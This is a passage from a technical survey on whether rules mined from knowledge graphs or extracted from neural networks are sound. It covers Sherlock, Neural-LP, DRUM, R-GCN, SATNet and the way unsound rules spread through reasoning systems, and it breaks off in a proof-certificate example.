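In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) ran AnyBURL for an hour on several graphs and kept the top 1 percent of the rules by various measures. They used these rules to answer questions about facts they had held back. Each question scored 1 if the right answer came first in the list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. On a graph of English words, the full set of rules averaged 0.50, the 1 percent with the most support averaged 0.48, and the 1 percent with the highest PCA confidence averaged 0.06.

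Rules with high PCA confidence were usually right when they applied, but they led to the right answer for only 6 percent of the questions. Support was better for coverage, because it is higher for rules that apply often. Eiter and colleagues suggest combining the two measures. Their test scores rules by how near the top of a list they put the right answer, so an unsound rule can score very well.

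### Rules that hold with high probability

Confidence describes the facts in the store. Drawing conclusions about other cases requires an assumption about how they relate to the recorded ones. Leslie Valiant made such an assumption in 2000 with PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics, a weaker standard of truth.

*Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) assumes that every case, past or future, comes from the same fixed probability distribution, which the program knows only through examples drawn from it. A statement is (1 − ε)-valid if it is true in a randomly drawn case with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the statement may be false in up to 5 percent of cases. This tolerance is the "approximately" in "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The "probably" allows for the chance that a program draws an unrepresentative sample and accepts a rule that fails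 more often than it should.

If the program can see every relevant fact, checking a learned rule against examples works like testing a rewrite rule on random inputs. A rule that fails in 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 random tests.

Missing facts make unsound rules harder to detect. Juba builds on earlier work by Loizos Michael, who measured how likely a counterexample is to be visible when it occurs. If this probability is at least η and a rule fails in more than a fraction ε of cases, each example exposes the failure with probability at least η × ε. Suppose a rule connects three facts, and each is independently hidden half the time. All three are visible in one case in eight, so η is 1/8. Rejecting a rule that fails 1 percent of the time then takes about 2,400 examples, compared with 300 when no facts are hidden.

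This calculation depends on why the facts are missing. Juba gives the example of a survey in which people with unusually high or low incomes are less willing to state them. In the worst case, only the exceptions are hidden, so η is zero and no amount of data will reveal that the rule is wrong. The same would happen with the citizenship rule if the store left out the citizenship of everyone who had changed it.

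An if-then statement counts as true whenever its premise is false. For example, the rule that everyone born in Monaco is a citizen of Peru is true of almost everyone in the world, since almost nobody was born in Monaco. If a rule is false in at most a share ε of all cases, and its premises hold in a share p, it can be wrong in up to ε/p of the cases where its premises hold. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, that is half. Confidence avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the premises hold.

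Valiant's original method learns rules first and then reasons with them. In Juba's extension, a program starts from the question and searches backwards for a proof, looking for statements from which the answer would follow. Whenever the examples support a statement that the proof needs, the program adds it to its knowledge and stops trying to prove it. This works for search methods in which extra knowledge changes the search only by ending parts of it early.

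The 2013 version of the method answered questions without listing the rules it relied on. The 2019 version lists them, so a person can inspect them. One possible use is fraud detection. Given a definition of legitimate behaviour and a set of transactions known to be legitimate, the program could look for visible properties that guarantee legitimacy. Investigators could then examine new transactions that lack those properties.

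### The cost of combining conclusions

Suppose a program relies on ten conclusions at once, each right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

The errors may not be independent. In the worst case, they never overlap, so each of the ten conclusions is wrong in a different 5 percent of cases, and all ten are right in only 50 percent. The figure can't be lower because the share of cases with an error can't exceed the sum of the ten failure rates. If the errors always occur together, all ten conclusions are right in 95 percent of cases.

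| Number of conclusions | Reliability of each | All right, if errors are independent | All right, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% | 95% |

The guaranteed minimum itself follows from a sound rule about probabilities. Jaeger's *Automatic Derivation of Probabilistic Inference Rules* shows how a program can derive the best possible bounds of this kind.

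The last row of the table suggests allowing less error in each rule as a remedy. In Cheng's account of Valiant's method, the error allowed for each rule is the total permitted error divided by the size of the rule set and the number of variables. The method also marks an answer as unknown when two learned rules contradict each other.

Confidence figures are even less safe to combine. Every penguin is a bird, and nearly all birds can fly, so two rules with very high confidence together imply that penguins can fly. The second rule has few exceptions among birds, but they include every penguin. The 50 percent guarantee applies only if each conclusion is 95 percent reliable in the cases where the program draws it.

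### Rules from web text

*Learning First-Order Horn Clauses from Web Text* (Schoenmackers, Etzioni and colleagues, 2010) describes Sherlock, a program that learned rules from about 250,000 distinct facts. Another program had extracted these facts from sentences on the web. Sherlock considered five million candidate rules and kept about 31,000.

Only a small share of all true facts appear on the web, so even a good rule would have low standard confidence. Sherlock instead checked whether a rule's premises made its conclusion much more likely. In the researchers' example, a storm in New York is unlikely on any given day, but low air pressure makes one far more likely, so it is a useful premise even if most low-pressure days stay calm. The gender of the city's mayor adds nothing, so Sherlock would leave it out. The increase in probability also had to be statistically significant. Either test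 on its own accepted about 180,000 rules.

A rule can pass both tests and still be wrong most of the time. Sherlock learned this one, which Schoenmackers and colleagues cite as an example of an unsound or incorrect rule:

```
BasedIn(company, city)   if  BasedIn(company, country)
                         and CapitalOf(city, country)
```

Volkswagen is a counterexample, since it is based in Germany but has its headquarters in Wolfsburg, not Berlin. Sherlock accepted the rule because companies are more likely to be in the capital than in a random city. If the chance is one in a thousand for a random city and one in five for the capital, the premises make the conclusion 200 times more likely, but it is still false four times out of five.

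The paper also lists five sample rules and marks some of them as unsound. One predicts that a writer born in a country's capital will return to that country, which is impossible for a writer who never left. Another, which seems safer, predicts that a food contains whatever chemicals its ingredients contain, but cooking can destroy some of them.

Despite such rules, Sherlock produced three times as many facts as the web text stated directly. This was with a probability cutoff at which about 80 percent of the accepted facts were correct. Sherlock did this by giving each rule a weight and each derived fact a probability. Longer rules generally got lower weights, since they combine more uncertain facts. No extracted fact counted as certain, however often it appeared on the web.

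Unsound or incorrect rules caused only about a third of Sherlock's mistakes. Another third came from ambiguous words, such as "Vancouver", which names two cities. The rest came from false facts. For example, the extraction program had taken from sentences about Deer Park, New York, that New York is in Suffolk County.

### Rules proposed by language models

Language models can now propose such rules directly, but researchers often filter the rules with the same measures. *ChatRule* (2023) describes an early system that prompts a language model for rules about a knowledge graph and ranks them by support, coverage and both kinds of confidence. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a different kind of neural network to generate rules, including ones whose conditions branch or form loops. It also relies on the two confidence measures.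 A better generator may find more good rules, but missing facts still distort their scores, as they do with AMIE.

Other filters test properties that are easier to check than truth. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), language models write rules that detect errors in tables, and the first filter removes any rule that a computer can't run. When the prompt included details of the parameters that the rules could use, 87 to 100 percent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the data. A rule that flags every correct entry as an error would also pass, so a separate filter checks whether the rules are correct.

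*BCL* (2026) describes a system for extracting information from text that begins by favouring rules whose wording the language model scores as natural. Natural wording is a poor guide to truth, since "every capitalised word is a name" is natural English but false. The system then adjusts each rule's weight by how well it performs on the task. Performance typically levels off after 3 to 5 percent of the training data. Using so little data saves time, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare exception.

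The strictest filters test each rule on labelled examples, as in inductive logic programming. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), a language model proposes a logical definition of a concept, and a program checks it on small artificial worlds in which every object has a label. The program finds exactly which objects the definition gets wrong, tries to repair it, and gives the best versions back to the model. Because each world is finite and fully described, the check is conclusive for those worlds, but a definition that fits all of them could still fail in another.

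Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, use a similar loop, in which the programming language Prolog tests the model's rules and reports what went wrong. A model that sees the names "parent" and "grandparent" may reproduce the rule from its training text. To check whether the models were learning from the examples, the researchers repeated the tests with the meaningful names disguised. Every model still found rules that passed, but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. The models could evidently learn from the examples alone, though familiar names helped.

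## Rules extracted from neural networks

Programs such as AMIE mine rules directly from stored facts. A neural network can learn from the same facts without producing any rules, and researchers then try to extract rules that describe what it has learned. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for doing this. People use these methods mainly to inspect networks whose weights they cannot interpret.

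Whether an extracted rule always matches the network's behavior is a separate question from whether the rule is true, because a rule can have either property without the other.

### Sound for the network

These networks take a set of facts as input and output the further facts they predict. A rule is sound for the network if, for every possible set of input facts, the network predicts everything that the rule derives from them. A set of rules is complete for the network if it derives everything that the network predicts. Researchers call a set of rules faithful if it is both sound and complete, which means that its output always matches the network's. The possible inputs include facts that are false and combinations that nobody will ever record, so agreement on all the training data is not enough to establish these properties.

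Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give a medical example. The input facts are that Alice has a fever, that fever can indicate flu or tuberculosis, that Alice has been in contact with Bob, and that Bob has flu. The network predicts that Alice has flu. One candidate rule is that people have every disease their symptoms can indicate. That rule also derives that Alice has tuberculosis, which the network doesn't predict, so the rule is unsound for the network. This longer rule fits better:

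```
diagnose(x, y)  if  has_symptom(x, z)  and  indicative_of(z, y)
                and contact(x, w)      and  diagnose(w, y)
```

Even if the network follows this rule on every input, the rule does not hold for all patients, because someone with a fever and a friend with flu may have a different infection.

In papers on rule extraction, "sound" often means sound for the network. Others, such as *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022), use the word differently. The "soundness filter" in that paper keeps the rules whose predictions agree often enough with the known facts, which is a test of standard confidence.

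### Why Neural-LP's rules didn't match the model

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, an influential system that learns rules by adjusting weights, as neural networks do. To decide whether two things have a given relation, Neural-LP assigns a weight to every chain of facts that connects them, based on the relations in the chain. It adds up these weights and predicts the relation if the total exceeds a threshold. To extract rules, a program lists the types of chain whose weight exceeds a second threshold, which the user can set separately.

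Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, studied how these rules relate to the model. Suppose that the prediction threshold is 0.75 and that this rule has a weight of 0.5:

```
may_know(x, z)  if  knows(x, y)  and  knows(y, z)
```

If Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Dan, the total is 0.5 and the model predicts nothing. If Ann also knows Cat and Cat knows Dan, the total is 1 and the model predicts that Ann may know Dan. With an extraction threshold of 0.4, the program outputs the rule, but the rule is unsound for the model because the model predicts nothing when there is only one shared acquaintance.

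Raising the extraction threshold to 0.75 or more solves this problem. Every rule that remains is sound for the model, because a single match already exceeds the prediction threshold and the other chains can't lower the total. But the program drops the rule about acquaintances, so no remaining rule explains the prediction about Ann and Dan.

No other set of Datalog rules would match this model either, because Neural-LP's predictions depend on how many matches exist, and a Datalog rule needs only one. Suppose some set derived that Ann may know Dan from the facts about Ben and Cat. Ordinary Datalog rules still apply when two of their variables stand for the same person, so the set would still derive this if Ben replaced Cat in every fact. But Ben would then be the only shared acquaintance, and the model would predict nothing.

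This gap was large in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues set the two thresholds equal and compared the extracted rules with the trained models. The rules often derived less than 3 percent of the facts that the models predicted on benchmarks from two knowledge graphs, and typically 5 to 30 percent on those from a third. Few rules can exceed even a low threshold on their own, because the weight of a three-step rule is a product of seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is only about 0.008.

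The researchers then changed the model to use the largest contribution instead of the sum. Two shared acquaintances now give 0.5, the same as one. Each prediction depends on a single chain, so the rules whose weights exceed the prediction threshold are exactly faithful. On 12 benchmarks, the modified model performed about as well as the original.

### DRUM and counting

*DRUM* (2019) describes a successor to Neural-LP that combines several sub-models and can follow relations backwards, for example from "child" to "parent". Its developers asked annotators to go down each system's ranked list of rules and stop at the first one that looked wrong. The annotators got further down DRUM's lists than Neural-LP's. One of Neural-LP's highly ranked rules was that if B is A's brother, then B is A's son. The annotators were judging whether the rules were true, but a true rule may still be a poor description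 of the model that produced it.

DRUM also counts matches, so its rules have the same problem as Neural-LP's. When Wang and colleagues extracted rules at the prediction threshold, the rules derived less than 7 percent of what the models predicted. They showed that rules with inequalities can close the gap. For example, a model that diagnoses flu after contact with at least two flu patients matches this rule:

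```
diagnose(x, y)  if  contact(x, z1)  and  diagnose(z1, y)
                and contact(x, z2)  and  diagnose(z2, y)
                and z1 ≠ z2
```

A finite set of such rules is always enough, because once there are enough matches for the total to pass the threshold, more matches make no difference. But the number of combinations grows so quickly that extracting the full set is usually impractical.

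Wang and colleagues offer two methods that need less computation. One extracts only the rules needed to explain a model's predictions on a particular dataset, which took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The other, MMDRUM, again replaces sums with maximums, so a faithful set of rules is easy to extract. Accuracy barely changed on several benchmarks but fell from 87.0 to 59.5 percent on one. MMDRUM can follow only one chain at a time, so it can't learn that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and also live there.

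### A network that changes its answer

Graph neural networks represent each item in a graph with a list of numbers. The list starts with a 1 for each label the item is known to have and a 0 for every other label. Each layer then recalculates every item's list from its own numbers and those of its neighbours, multiplied by learned weights. The weights for neighbours depend on the relation that connects them to the item. Most of these networks replace negative results with zero between layers. After the last layer, the network predicts a label for an item if the label's number reaches a threshold. To predict relations, researchers can add a node for each pair of items and treat the relations as its labels.

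Here is a toy network with one layer and a threshold of 0.5 for the label P. Each neighbour through the relation R adds 1 to an item's value, and each neighbour through the relation S subtracts 0.1. An obvious candidate rule is:

```
P(x)  if  R(x, y)
```

| R-neighbours | S-neighbours | Value | Does the network predict P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | **no** |
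| 2 | 6 | 1.4 | yes |
| 2 | 15 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 16 | 0.4 | **no** |

The rule fails when an item has six S-neighbours. A stricter rule that requires two different R-neighbours still holds with six but fails with sixteen. Any rule has a finite number of conditions, so enough S-neighbours will always outweigh them. Therefore, no Datalog rule that concludes P is sound for this network, although the first rule would pass every test on graphs where no item has more than five S-neighbours.

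Datalog rules are monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. This is because facts that satisfy a rule's conditions still satisfy them after other facts are added. The toy network is not monotonic because its S-neighbours have a negative weight. If every weight is zero or positive, and each layer combines neighbours by taking a sum or a maximum, adding facts never lowers the network's values and so never removes a prediction.

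### Proving a rule with a few small graphs

For a monotonic network, a handful of tests is enough to prove that a rule is sound for it. Consider this rule:

```
advises(x, y)  if  teaches(x, y)  and  professor(x)
```

The tester builds the smallest sets of facts that satisfy the conditions. There are two, since x and y may be different people or the same person:

1. Ann is a professor and teaches Ben.
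2. Ann is a professor and teaches herself.

The tester runs the network on each set of facts. If the network predicts that Ann advises Ben in the first case and that she advises herself in the second, the rule is sound for that network. If either prediction is missing, the corresponding set is a counterexample.

These two runs cover every possible graph, because any graph where the rule applies contains a copy of one of the two small sets, perhaps with different names. The names don't matter, because the network uses only labels and connections. Any other facts in the graph can't remove a prediction, because the network is monotonic. A rule with three variables needs five small sets, one for each way the variables can be equal or distinct.

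It is easy to overlook cases where two variables refer to the same item. Suppose each R-neighbour adds 0.3 and the threshold is still 0.5. The rule "P(x) if R(x, y) and R(x, z)" holds when y and z are different items, because the value is 0.6. If they are the same item, the value is only 0.3 and the rule fails. Adding the condition y ≠ z makes the rule sound for the network.

The check works only if the network is monotonic. The toy network with S-neighbours would pass it for "P(x) if R(x, y)" because the small graphs contain no S-neighbours.

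The check comes from *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), which also proves the stronger result that every network in a broad class of monotonic networks has a Datalog program, possibly with inequalities, that always gives the same output.

### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

Popular graph networks usually have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined one of the best known, R-GCN, using a version that sums the neighbours' numbers. A network with negative weights can still have some monotonic outputs, so they analysed each output separately. They traced the signs of the weights through the layers to find outputs that new facts can never lower, and applied the finite check to them. They tested the remaining outputs for the effect seen in the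 toy network, where adding more and more facts of a certain kind lowers the value without limit. If this can happen to an output, no Datalog rule with that output as its conclusion is sound for the network.

The researchers planted simple rules in two standard knowledge graphs for the networks to learn. For example, they chose relations R and S and added S(x, y) wherever the graph contained R(x, y). They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points. They also trained networks while setting any negative weight to zero after every step, which makes the whole network monotonic.

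| Planted rules | Source graph | Accuracy, ordinary R-GCN | Accuracy, no negative weights | Planted rules sound for the network with no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R implies S | English words | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| R works both ways | English words | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| R implies S, many more examples | English words | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |
| R implies S | General facts | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
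| R works both ways | General facts | 94.0% | 98.1% | 91% |
| R implies S, many more examples | General facts | 98.9% | 99.7% | 52% |

No Datalog rule, including the planted ones, was sound for the ordinary R-GCNs on any dataset, because new facts could lower every output without limit. This was true even of the networks with 99.7 percent accuracy on data that consisted largely of the planted rules' consequences.

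The networks without negative weights were usually at least as accurate, and many of the planted rules were sound for them. But accuracy was again a poor predictor of soundness. The network in the last row was 99.7 percent accurate, yet only about half of the planted rules were sound for it.

### Trading accuracy for sound rules

Some of the datasets also contained planted rules with exceptions, such as "if R(x, y), and y has no S-neighbour, then T(x, y)". A monotonic network can't learn the exception, because a new S-neighbour would have to remove a prediction. Morris and colleagues tried a compromise on these datasets. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero, choosing the cut-off so that more than a given share of the outputs became monotonic. These are the results for one dataset that mixed simple rules with rules that had exceptions:

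| Training method | Accuracy | Simple planted rules sound for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% of outputs monotonic | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% of outputs monotonic | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Accuracy fell with each step towards monotonicity. On another mixed dataset, the networks with no negative weights found 85 percent of the true facts, but only 59 percent of their predictions were true, apparently because they had learned the rules without the exceptions.

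The trade-off was less clear on ordinary benchmarks with no planted rules. Removing negative weights raised accuracy on all three datasets, from 60 to 92 percent in one case. Part of this gain may come from the choice of prediction threshold, since the researchers had few useful examples for setting it. The results still suggest that negative weights aren't always necessary for good predictions.

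### Averages and empty conditions

Many graph networks average the numbers from an item's neighbours instead of adding them. Averaging isn't monotonic even when all the weights are positive. Suppose a network predicts that an item belongs to a class if at least half of the item's neighbours have the label U. An item whose only neighbour has U meets this condition, but adding two neighbours without U lowers the share to a third, so the network no longer makes the prediction.

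*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, November 2025) identifies which monotonic rules can be sound for networks that use mean aggregation and have no negative weights. It covers a broad class of rules, including ones with "or" and with conditions such as "at least three neighbours". Any rule in this class that is sound for a network follows from much simpler sound rules, which can mention an item's own labels and whether it has any neighbour through a given relation, but no properties of that neighbour.

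Suppose the rule "x has label A if it has an R-neighbour with label B" is sound for a network that averages over neighbours. The rule must then hold for an item with one such neighbour and any number of unlabelled R-neighbours. As the number of unlabelled neighbours grows, the average approaches what it would be with unlabelled neighbours alone. The network's value never drops below the threshold for predicting A, so it can't be below the threshold in the limit either. The network must therefore also predict A for an item with a single unlabelled R-neighbour, so the condition about B is unnecessary. One small graph is enough to check each of the simpler rules, which have no such condition.

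Some of the rules that passed this check had no conditions, such as the rule that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks found an average of two such rules for networks trained on data about universities, and 29 for networks trained on a graph of general facts.

This rule was sound for the network, which did predict that every department, student and professor was a publication. It arose because the publications in the data had no incoming links, and these networks pass information along the direction of the links. To recognise a publication, the network had to predict the label for an item about which it had received no information. The network had no negative weights, so further information could not lower the value, and it predicted the same label for everything else. Its overall accuracy was still 91.5 percent, so the mistake would have been hard to detect from a test score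 alone, but anyone who reads the rule can see it.

Other rules were wrong in less obvious ways. One network had learned the sensible rule that research assistants are graduate students, but also that all graduate students are research assistants. On the graph of English words with relations that work both ways, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy, yet almost no monotonic rule was sound for them. With averaging and this way of representing pairs, a sound rule can only link relations between the same two items in the same order, so "If R(x, y), then R(y, x)" can't be sound.

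### False rules that follow from the design

A network's design can also force it to follow false rules. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, studied networks that predict a relation by comparing two items' lists of numbers. A popular formula for this, DistMult, multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists by a weight for the relation and adds up the results:

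```
score(x, y)  =  r₁ × x₁ × y₁  +  r₂ × x₂ × y₂  +  ...
```

The score stays the same if x and y change places. A network that predicts that Tolkien was born in Bloemfontein must therefore also predict that Bloemfontein was born in Tolkien, however much data it is trained on.

A similar problem affects the rule that people are citizens of the country that contains their birthplace. The network calculates the person's numbers and the country's numbers separately, so comparing them can't establish whether the person's birthplace and a town in that country are the same place. For monotonic networks that take the maximum over neighbours, the researchers proved that a rule of this kind can be sound only if a broader rule is also sound, one whose conditions on the person and on the country have nothing in common. For example, the broader rule might make anyone born in any town a citizen of every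 country that contains a town. An audit that found only the sensible citizenship rule would give a misleading picture of the network.

### Sudoku rules from SATNet

For most knowledge graphs, nobody has a complete list of the true rules to compare with the extracted ones, but the rules of puzzles such as Sudoku are known. SATNet, a neural network, learns logical constraints from solved examples, including Sudoku puzzles. Its designers intended its main table of weights to represent a list of constraints, with 1, −1 or 0 for each variable in each constraint. But training produces fractions, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, found that rounding them gave rules that couldn't solve any test puzzles. When they put the real rules of Sudoku into the table by hand, SATNet solved only 54 percent of the puzzles.

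Li and colleagues therefore combined the table of weights into one weight for each pair of true-or-false variables, such as "this cell contains a 3" and "that cell contains a 3". Each weight raises or lowers a total score when the two variables have the same value, and the solution is the assignment with the highest total. An exact solver can find this assignment, whereas SATNet only approximates it.

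They tested this on 4 × 4 Sudoku, using all 85,632 puzzles that have exactly one solution and no unnecessary clues. For every puzzle, the extracted rules had a single best solution, which was the correct one. This proves that the extracted rules are equivalent to the true rules for all 4 × 4 puzzles with one solution, because any such puzzle with extra clues contains one of the 85,632. After adding the constraint that no cell contains two digits, they also proved equivalence for puzzles with several solutions.

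SATNet itself solved 99.89 percent of the test puzzles. On the few it got wrong, its output differed from that of the rules extracted from its weights. The rules were correct, but they did not describe the network's behaviour exactly. They are a better choice than the network for solving Sudoku, but they can't be relied on completely to predict what the network will do.

The method didn't scale to the usual 9 × 9 grid. The extracted rules had hundreds of thousands of parts, and after several hours the solvers had neither proved them correct nor found a counterexample. SATNet solved 88.3 percent of the 9 × 9 puzzles. For every puzzle it got wrong, the extracted rules gave the correct solution a higher score than SATNet's answer, which suggests that the network had learned useful constraints but searched for solutions poorly.

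### Should a network have sound rules?

Morris and colleagues take the absence of sound rules in R-GCN as a reason to doubt that such networks generalise well. One reply is that some correct reasoning is non-monotonic. A doctor who suspects measles because of a rash should drop the diagnosis if a blood test rules it out. A network that reasons well about such cases has to withdraw some predictions when new facts are added, so the obvious Datalog rules can't be sound for it. On the mixed dataset, R-GCN was 22 percentage points more accurate than the network with no negative weights, partly because it could learn exceptions.

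This reply doesn't justify the results on the datasets whose planted rules had no exceptions. If the planted rule is that R implies S, then S should still follow from R whatever other facts are added. A network that stops predicting S once enough irrelevant facts are added has learned something other than the rule.

How much this matters depends on how many added facts it takes to defeat a rule. The proof about R-GCN shows that enough added facts will defeat any rule, but not whether real graphs contain that many. If each S-neighbour in the toy network subtracted 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would take 501 of them to defeat the rule. The rule would then be safe in a family tree, but perhaps not in a graph that links a country to thousands of towns.

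A rule can also state such a limit itself. "P(x) if R(x, y) and x has at most five S-neighbours" is sound for the original toy network. It isn't a Datalog rule, because adding a sixth neighbour cancels its conclusion. Morris and Horrocks use similar rules to explain individual predictions of averaging networks without negative weights. For any such prediction, they can construct a sound rule that describes the item's surroundings and limits how many other neighbours it may have. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, so a person would struggle to judge whether one was true.

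## Adding discovered rules to a reasoning system

A reasoning system applies a new rule together with all its existing ones, so a mistake in one rule can affect conclusions that seem unrelated to it.

### How one unsound rule spreads

If someone adds affirming the consequent to a sound system, a proof of 3 = 5 takes only four lines:

```
1. 6 is divisible by 4                from the unsound rule
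2. 6 is not divisible by 4            true
3. 6 is divisible by 4, or 3 = 5      from line 1
4. 3 = 5                              from lines 2 and 3
```

Line 3 uses the rule that "P or Q" follows from P. Line 4 uses the rule that if "P or Q" is true and P is false, then Q is true. Both rules are sound. Any statement could take the place of 3 = 5, so the system can now prove everything, and a proof no longer shows that a statement is true. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

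Plain Datalog is safe from explosion because it has no negation and can't express a contradiction. A false conclusion affects only the conclusions derived from it. If the citizenship rule wrongly derives that Tolkien was South African, a rule about who can vote in South Africa will also give a wrong result, but conclusions about molecules in the same store won't change.

An e-graph has no negation either, but false equalities can do just as much damage. Suppose a program tested |x| = x only on positive numbers and accepted it. If the e-graph contains |−1| and the other expressions below, these merges follow:

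| Merge | Reason |
|---|---|
| \|−1\| = 1 | ordinary calculation |
| \|−1\| = −1 | the unsound rule |
| 1 = −1 | both are equal to \|−1\| |
| 2 = 0 | 1 + 1 and −1 + 1 now have the same parts |
| x = 0 | (x / 2) × 2 and (x / 2) × 0 now have the same parts |

The last line holds for every fraction x, because (x / 2) × 2 simplifies to x and (x / 2) × 0 simplifies to 0. A compiler choosing the expression in each class that takes the least computation could then replace an entire calculation with 0. Ruler would stop when 1 and −1 merged, but a program without that safeguard would continue.

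### Tonk

Soundness can be checked one rule at a time only if the symbols already have a fixed meaning. In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", and gave it two rules instead of a meaning:

```
A                    A tonk B
----------           ----------
A tonk B             B
```

The rule on the left lets us infer "7 is prime tonk 3 = 5" from "7 is prime", and the rule on the right then lets us infer 3 = 5. Prior was arguing against the view that the rules for using a connective fully determine its meaning, which would make tonk as legitimate as "and".

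The left rule is sound if tonk means "or", and the right rule is sound if it means "and". But no single reading makes both sound, because when A is true and B is false, the left rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the right rule requires it to be false. A program that invents its own symbols could accept a similarly incompatible pair of rules if it checked each rule under a different reading.

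Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can define a connective as long as they form a conservative extension of the existing system, meaning that they add no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. The usual rules for "and" pass this test. Tonk fails because its rules let us derive "3 = 5" from "7 is prime", and neither statement contains "tonk".

Belnap's test suits new definitions and notation, but it doesn't establish soundness, because a conservative extension of an unsound system is still unsound. Some useful additions also fail the test, such as a true statement about numbers that the old system was too weak to prove. The citizenship rule fails too, because its purpose is to predict new facts about people and countries already in the store.

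### Derivable and admissible rules

Some rules add no new conclusions at all, but they can still differ in how safe they are. Consider a board game with numbered squares, in which a token starts on square 0 and moves forward two squares at a time:

```
0 is reachable
n + 2 is reachable     if n is reachable
```

A program might discover that if n is reachable, so is n + 4. This rule is derivable because the existing rules already lead from its premise to its conclusion, in this case by moving twice. Adding a derivable rule can shorten proofs but doesn't let the system prove anything new, and this remains true whatever else anyone adds to the system later.

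The program might also discover that if n + 2 is reachable, so is n. The existing rules only lead forwards, so they can't derive n from n + 2, but the new rule never gives a wrong answer in this game because a token can get to n + 2 only from n. Such a rule is called admissible because it adds no theorems to the system as it stands.

If the designers add a ladder from square 0 to square 5, the new axiom "5 is reachable" is true, but the backward rule derives from it the false conclusions that squares 3 and 1 are reachable. The forward rule correctly derives that square 9 is reachable. The backward rule can fail even without the ladder, if someone assumes for the sake of argument that 5 is reachable and reasons from there.

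A program that only looks at a system's theorems can't tell whether a rule is derivable in that system, because a rule with no derivation can also fit every theorem. Someone therefore has to look for a derivation, and recheck any rule that lacks one whenever the system changes.

### Checks on a whole rule set

Developers can also check a rule set as a whole. These checks find real faults, but false rules can pass all of them.

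| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | rules that give different results for the same case | false rules that agree with each other |
| Circularity | rules that depend on themselves | a chain of derivations that starts from a false rule |
| Redundancy | rules that follow from the others | any false rule, if the others are sound |
| Non-termination | rules that could rewrite an expression forever | false rules that always stop |
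| Inconsistency | a derivation of something like 0 = 1 | contradictions beyond the search limit, and false rules that cause none |

A program finds conflicts between rewrite rules by looking for expressions that two rules rewrite differently, such as 0 / 0 for the rules 0 / x → 0 and x / x → 1. Knuth–Bendix completion, a method from 1970, checks every pair of rules this way. A conflict shows that some rule is wrong, but not which one. A wrong rule can also cause no conflict. For example, max(x, y) → x is false for max, but it never conflicts with max(x, x) → x because both rules are true of a function that returns its first input.

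Circular rules are often harmless. Applying "if x is married to y, then y is married to x" twice returns the original statement. The rule is sound, though a program that searches backwards from a question may loop. Circular justification is worse because it can lead a program to accept false rules. Enumo and GPS accept some candidates because they follow from trusted rules. If a program instead let untested candidates justify each other, it could accept both x × 0 = x and x × 0 + y = x + y. Both are false, but the second follows from the first, and the first follows from the second when y is 0.

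A redundancy check never removes a false rule from a set whose other rules are all sound, because anything that follows from sound rules is sound. The false rule can also make sound rules look redundant, because so many rules can be derived with its help.

Newcomb's test for endless rewriting requires each rule to produce a smaller expression. It doesn't check soundness, so it would accept the false rule x + y → x and reject the sound rule x + y → y + x. No program can decide for every set of rewrite rules whether rewriting always stops, so practical tests reject some sets for which it would.

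A search for inconsistency, like Ruler's safeguard, runs the rules and checks whether they produce a contradiction. However long it ran, it would not find the error in the two rules for max unless the system also had a rule that revealed it, such as max(x, y) = max(y, x).

### Proving rules once

A more reliable approach is to prove each rule before adding it. *IsaRare* (Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does part of this for the SMT solver cvc5. It translates the solver's rewrite rules into statements for the proof assistant Isabelle, where each one can be proved as a lemma. After that, cvc5 can use the rule repeatedly without it having to be proved again.

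However, the proof covers only the Isabelle version of the rule. Lachnitt and colleagues note that the translation becomes another component to trust. The cvc5 code that applies the rule must also be trusted, and it may not implement the written rule exactly.

### Checking every run

The alternative is to have the solver write a proof certificate each time it runs, and to believe only what a small checker confirms. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a compact example. The certificate has to show that no values of x and y satisfy the first four lines:

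```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
5. x                  using 1, 2
6. contradiction      using 5, 3, 4
```

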